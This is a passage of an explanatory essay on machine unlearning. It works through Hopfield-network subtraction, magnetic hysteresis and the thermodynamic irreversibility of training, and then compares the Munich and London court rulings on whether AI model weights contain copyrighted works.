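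An unlearned model can resemble the turned cylinder, because its hidden states may still depend on the forgotten fact even when its answers no longer do. The comparison shows what incomplete removal could look like, but Norton's theorems about entropy don't apply to models. Probes and relearning tests are needed to check whether a given model keeps such a trace.

### A network in which subtraction works

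There is one kind of neural network for which a physical description leads directly to an exact method of removal. John Hopfield introduced it in 1982, using mathematics from the physics of magnets. A Hopfield network consists of units that are each either +1 or −1, and every pair of units has a connection with a certain strength. A positive connection favours equal values and a negative one favours opposite values. The network repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of the weighted sum of the others, and leaves it alone if the sum is zero. Each change lowers an energy

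E = −(sum over all pairs of w_ij s_i s_j)

where w_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and s_i and s_j are their values. The units stop changing when the energy reaches the bottom of a valley, and these valleys are the network's memories. If the units start from a damaged version of a stored pattern, they will often settle into the complete one.

To store a pattern, one adds the product of each pair of its values to the corresponding connection. These products form a grid called an outer product. The table shows this for a four-unit network and the patterns p = (1, 1, 1, 1) and q = (1, 1, −1, −1).

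| Connection | Contribution of p | Contribution of q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1–4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both patterns are stable. In q, for example, unit 3 receives 2 × (−1) = −2 from unit 4 and nothing from the others, so it stays at −1. Each pattern contributed to all six connections, but in four of them the contributions cancel to zero. Inspecting a single connection wouldn't reveal which patterns the network holds.

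Subtracting q's column from the totals removes q. Every connection then has a strength of 1, as it would if the network had stored only p. Starting from q, unit 1 now receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and flips, so the network no longer keeps q. The energy of q rises from −4 to 2, while that of p falls from −4 to −6. This is exact unlearning, even though the information was spread over every connection. It works whichever pattern was stored first, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

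Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer used the word "unlearning" in 1983, long before Cao and Yang wrote about machine unlearning, but for a different purpose. Storing several patterns can create false memories, which are valleys that match none of them. Their procedure starts the network in a random state, lets it settle, and subtracts a small fraction of the outer product of the state it reaches from the weights. Repeating this weakens the false memories and makes the real ones easier to recall. The procedure uses the same subtraction, but it doesn't delete a chosen pattern.

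Exact subtraction works in a Hopfield network because q contributes the same six numbers whatever else the network has stored. In a deep network, an example's contribution depends on what came before it, as in the two-parameter model that showed path dependence. Training on A moved that model from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and training on B then changed it by (−0.5, −0.5). Subtracting A's recorded change from the final parameters would give (−0.5, −0.5), but a model trained on B alone stays at (0, 0), because B's change was a correction of what A had done.

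The regression and the Hopfield network allow exact removal because each example adds a fixed amount to a total. Any comparison that implies fixed contributions, such as adding weighed ingredients, will make deep networks look easier to reverse than they are. Removal can also look harder than it is if a comparison emphasises only how thoroughly the ingredients are mixed.

### How much to conclude from failed comparisons

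One objection to these comparisons, which seems correct, is that likeness to a physical process proves nothing about whether data can be removed from a model. A network resembles a cake in that its training examples aren't separate, and a disk in that it can be copied and overwritten. These resemblances suggest opposite conclusions, and only a proof or an experiment on the model can settle the question.

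Objections to individual comparisons, even taken together, don't show that no physical process is a fair model of unlearning. Cooper and colleagues reject the comparison with a database, Lipton rejects the idea of a catalogue of facts, and Farella Braun + Martel object to the comparison with a smoothie because a smoothie makes no new strawberries. The Hopfield network is a counterexample to the broader claim, since equations from the physics of magnets describe exactly how its memories form and how to remove one.

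Magnets also offer a parallel to path dependence. Suppose a tiny magnetic grain turns north when the surrounding field rises above +1 and south when it falls below −1. The grain will point north if the field goes to +2 and back to zero, but south if the field goes to −2 and back to zero. Its direction depends on the field's history as well as its present value, which physicists call hysteresis. Similarly, two models trained on the same data in different orders can end with different parameters.

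Hysteresis also resembles training in that removing a cause need not remove its effect. Switching off the field doesn't demagnetise the grain, and deleting a file from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. Heating a magnet above a certain temperature destroys its magnetisation whatever its history, much as retraining from random parameters discards everything the old model learned.

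The comparison with a magnetic grain is less helpful for selective removal. A field of −2 leaves the grain pointing south whichever way it pointed before, so one strong field removes all effects of its history. In the two-parameter model, later training on B left part of the effect of A in place. The grain also has only one property to reset, while a language model has many abilities that the developer wants to keep.

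*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) presents a theory that describes training more closely. It considers a model that takes one training step forward and then one backward. The backward step uses the gradient at the new position, which differs from the gradient at the old one, so the model doesn't return to where it began.

The regression point (3, 6) shows the size of the effect. Its gradient is 9w − 18. Starting from w = 1, the slope of a model that never had this point, a training step with η = 0.1 moves w to 1.9. The gradient there is only −0.9, so one step of gradient ascent moves w back to 1.81. The model has undone a tenth of what it learned. Taking ten steps of 0.01 in each direction does much better and ends at about 1.08, and a hundred steps of 0.001 end at about 1.01. For small steps, the error from one step forward and one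 back is approximately

η² × (curvature) × (gradient)

which gives 0.01 × 9 × (−9) = −0.81 here, the exact difference between 1 and 1.81.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for small steps, this measure agrees with three others. Two come from comparing training in steps with smooth, continuous motion. The third comes from thermodynamics. It adds a little random noise to training and compares the probability of a sequence of steps with that of the reverse sequence. All four lead to the same quantity, (η/4)‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. Training behaves approximately as if it were minimising the loss plus this quantity, so it tends towards places with small gradients.

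Training can be irreversible in this sense without destroying information. Anyone who knows the example and the step size can solve w − 0.1(9w − 18) = 1.9 and recover w = 1. The starting value can't be recovered by calculation only when the step size is exactly 1/9, because every starting value then ends at w = 2. A developer can also save the earlier parameters.

The theory also concerns the most recent step, while a deletion request usually concerns an example the model saw thousands of steps earlier. Reversing all of those steps would also remove what the model learned from the retained data. Ziyin and colleagues mention unlearning as a reason to study irreversibility, but they don't test any unlearning method. Their result helps explain why gradient ascent fails to retrace training, but it doesn't establish the minimum resources needed for removal.

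They warn that calling the step size a temperature may be misleading, even though larger steps usually make training fluctuate more. They trained a small two-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. After 1,000 steps, they increased or decreased the step size by a factor of five. The larger step size led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas a simple linear model showed the usual increase. They attribute this to the transformer having many solutions, which lets it drift to one with smaller gradients, while a linear model has only one minimum.

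This is a good use of a physical comparison because it assigns the model a measurable property, and an experiment shows where the model lacks that property. The strong argument would rule out such work before anyone did the experiment.

### Whether the weights contain a work

Courts face a related question when copyright owners claim that a trained model is itself a copy of their works. Judges in Munich and London answered it differently in November 2025.

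In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. OpenAI agreed that it had trained on them but denied that its models contained copies. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, very simple prompts, such as a request for a song's refrain, were enough to produce the lyrics. The texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* identifies the models as versions 4 and 4o.

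The court ruled on 11 November that the models contained reproductions. Taylor Wessing (2025) translates the central finding as "The song lyrics at issue are reproducibly fixed in the models." The court did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail, and it rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. The law firm CMS explains that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist only as probability values spread over many parameters, as long as the model can produce recognisable lyrics.

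German and EU law allow some copying for automated analysis of text and data. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), this exception covered copies made while preparing the training data but not the training of the model itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and it largely upheld GEMA's claim for damages.

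The disk comparison would have helped OpenAI, because a lyric has no address in the model. The court instead asked what the model could reproduce. That is a reasonable test of whether a copy exists, but it isn't a method for removing one. It also leaves open whether lyrics would still be "fixed" in the parameters if unlearning stopped simple prompts from producing them but brief further training brought them back.

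OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says the ruling misunderstands how models work, because they learn statistical relationships from very large datasets and store no copies that anyone can simply retrieve. That can be true of most training data, but it doesn't address lyrics that a model recites on request. Wyczik objects on more legal grounds in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, arguing that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction too far by applying it to memorisation that is incidental to training.

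In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that the training had infringed its copyright, but dropped this claim at the end of the trial because the evidence suggested that all the training took place outside the United Kingdom, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. Getty also dropped a claim about the pictures the model produced. Its stated reason was that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question, which is suppression. Mondaq doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory.

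Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an infringing copy. According to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that importing the model into the UK was unlawful because making its weights there would have infringed copyright. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this, accepting that copyright works alter the weights during training but finding that the finished model doesn't store any of those works. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports that Getty won only a narrow part of its separate trademark claim, after its watermark appeared in some generated pictures.

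The rulings differ more in how they treat storage than in their facts. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics when given little more than a request. The London court no longer had to rule on any output claim, and it found on the evidence that the weights had never contained copies of Getty's photographs. Both findings could be right, since models memorise some works and not others. But the courts' reasoning conflicts in part. If patterns learned in training can amount to a copy whenever the model reproduces the work, as in Munich, then calling the weights a product of patterns doesn't show that they contain no copy.

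In July 2026, the Munich court ruled that the music generator Suno must pay damages, as Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the case involved six sample compositions, and the court found that memorising them in the model was a reproduction. The court compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which save space by discarding some detail.

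This comparison is better than the disk or the smoothie for the question the court had to answer. A JPEG file describes small blocks of the picture as combinations of wave patterns, rather than listing the colour of each point. Nothing in the file looks like the picture, yet a program can rebuild a recognisable copy from it. A model that can reproduce a song has the same property. But the likeness holds only for works that the model can reproduce, which are only some of those it trained on. The model also needs a suitable prompt, whereas a JPEG file always gives back its picture. The comparison also doesn't help with removal, because a JPEG usually holds one picture and its owner can delete the whole file.

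The Freelance thinks the Suno ruling directly contradicts the London judgment, though higher courts may reduce the conflict. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty abandoned its claim about training, so the appeal can address whether the weights are an infringing copy, but not whether training a model on copyright works in the United Kingdom would be lawful.
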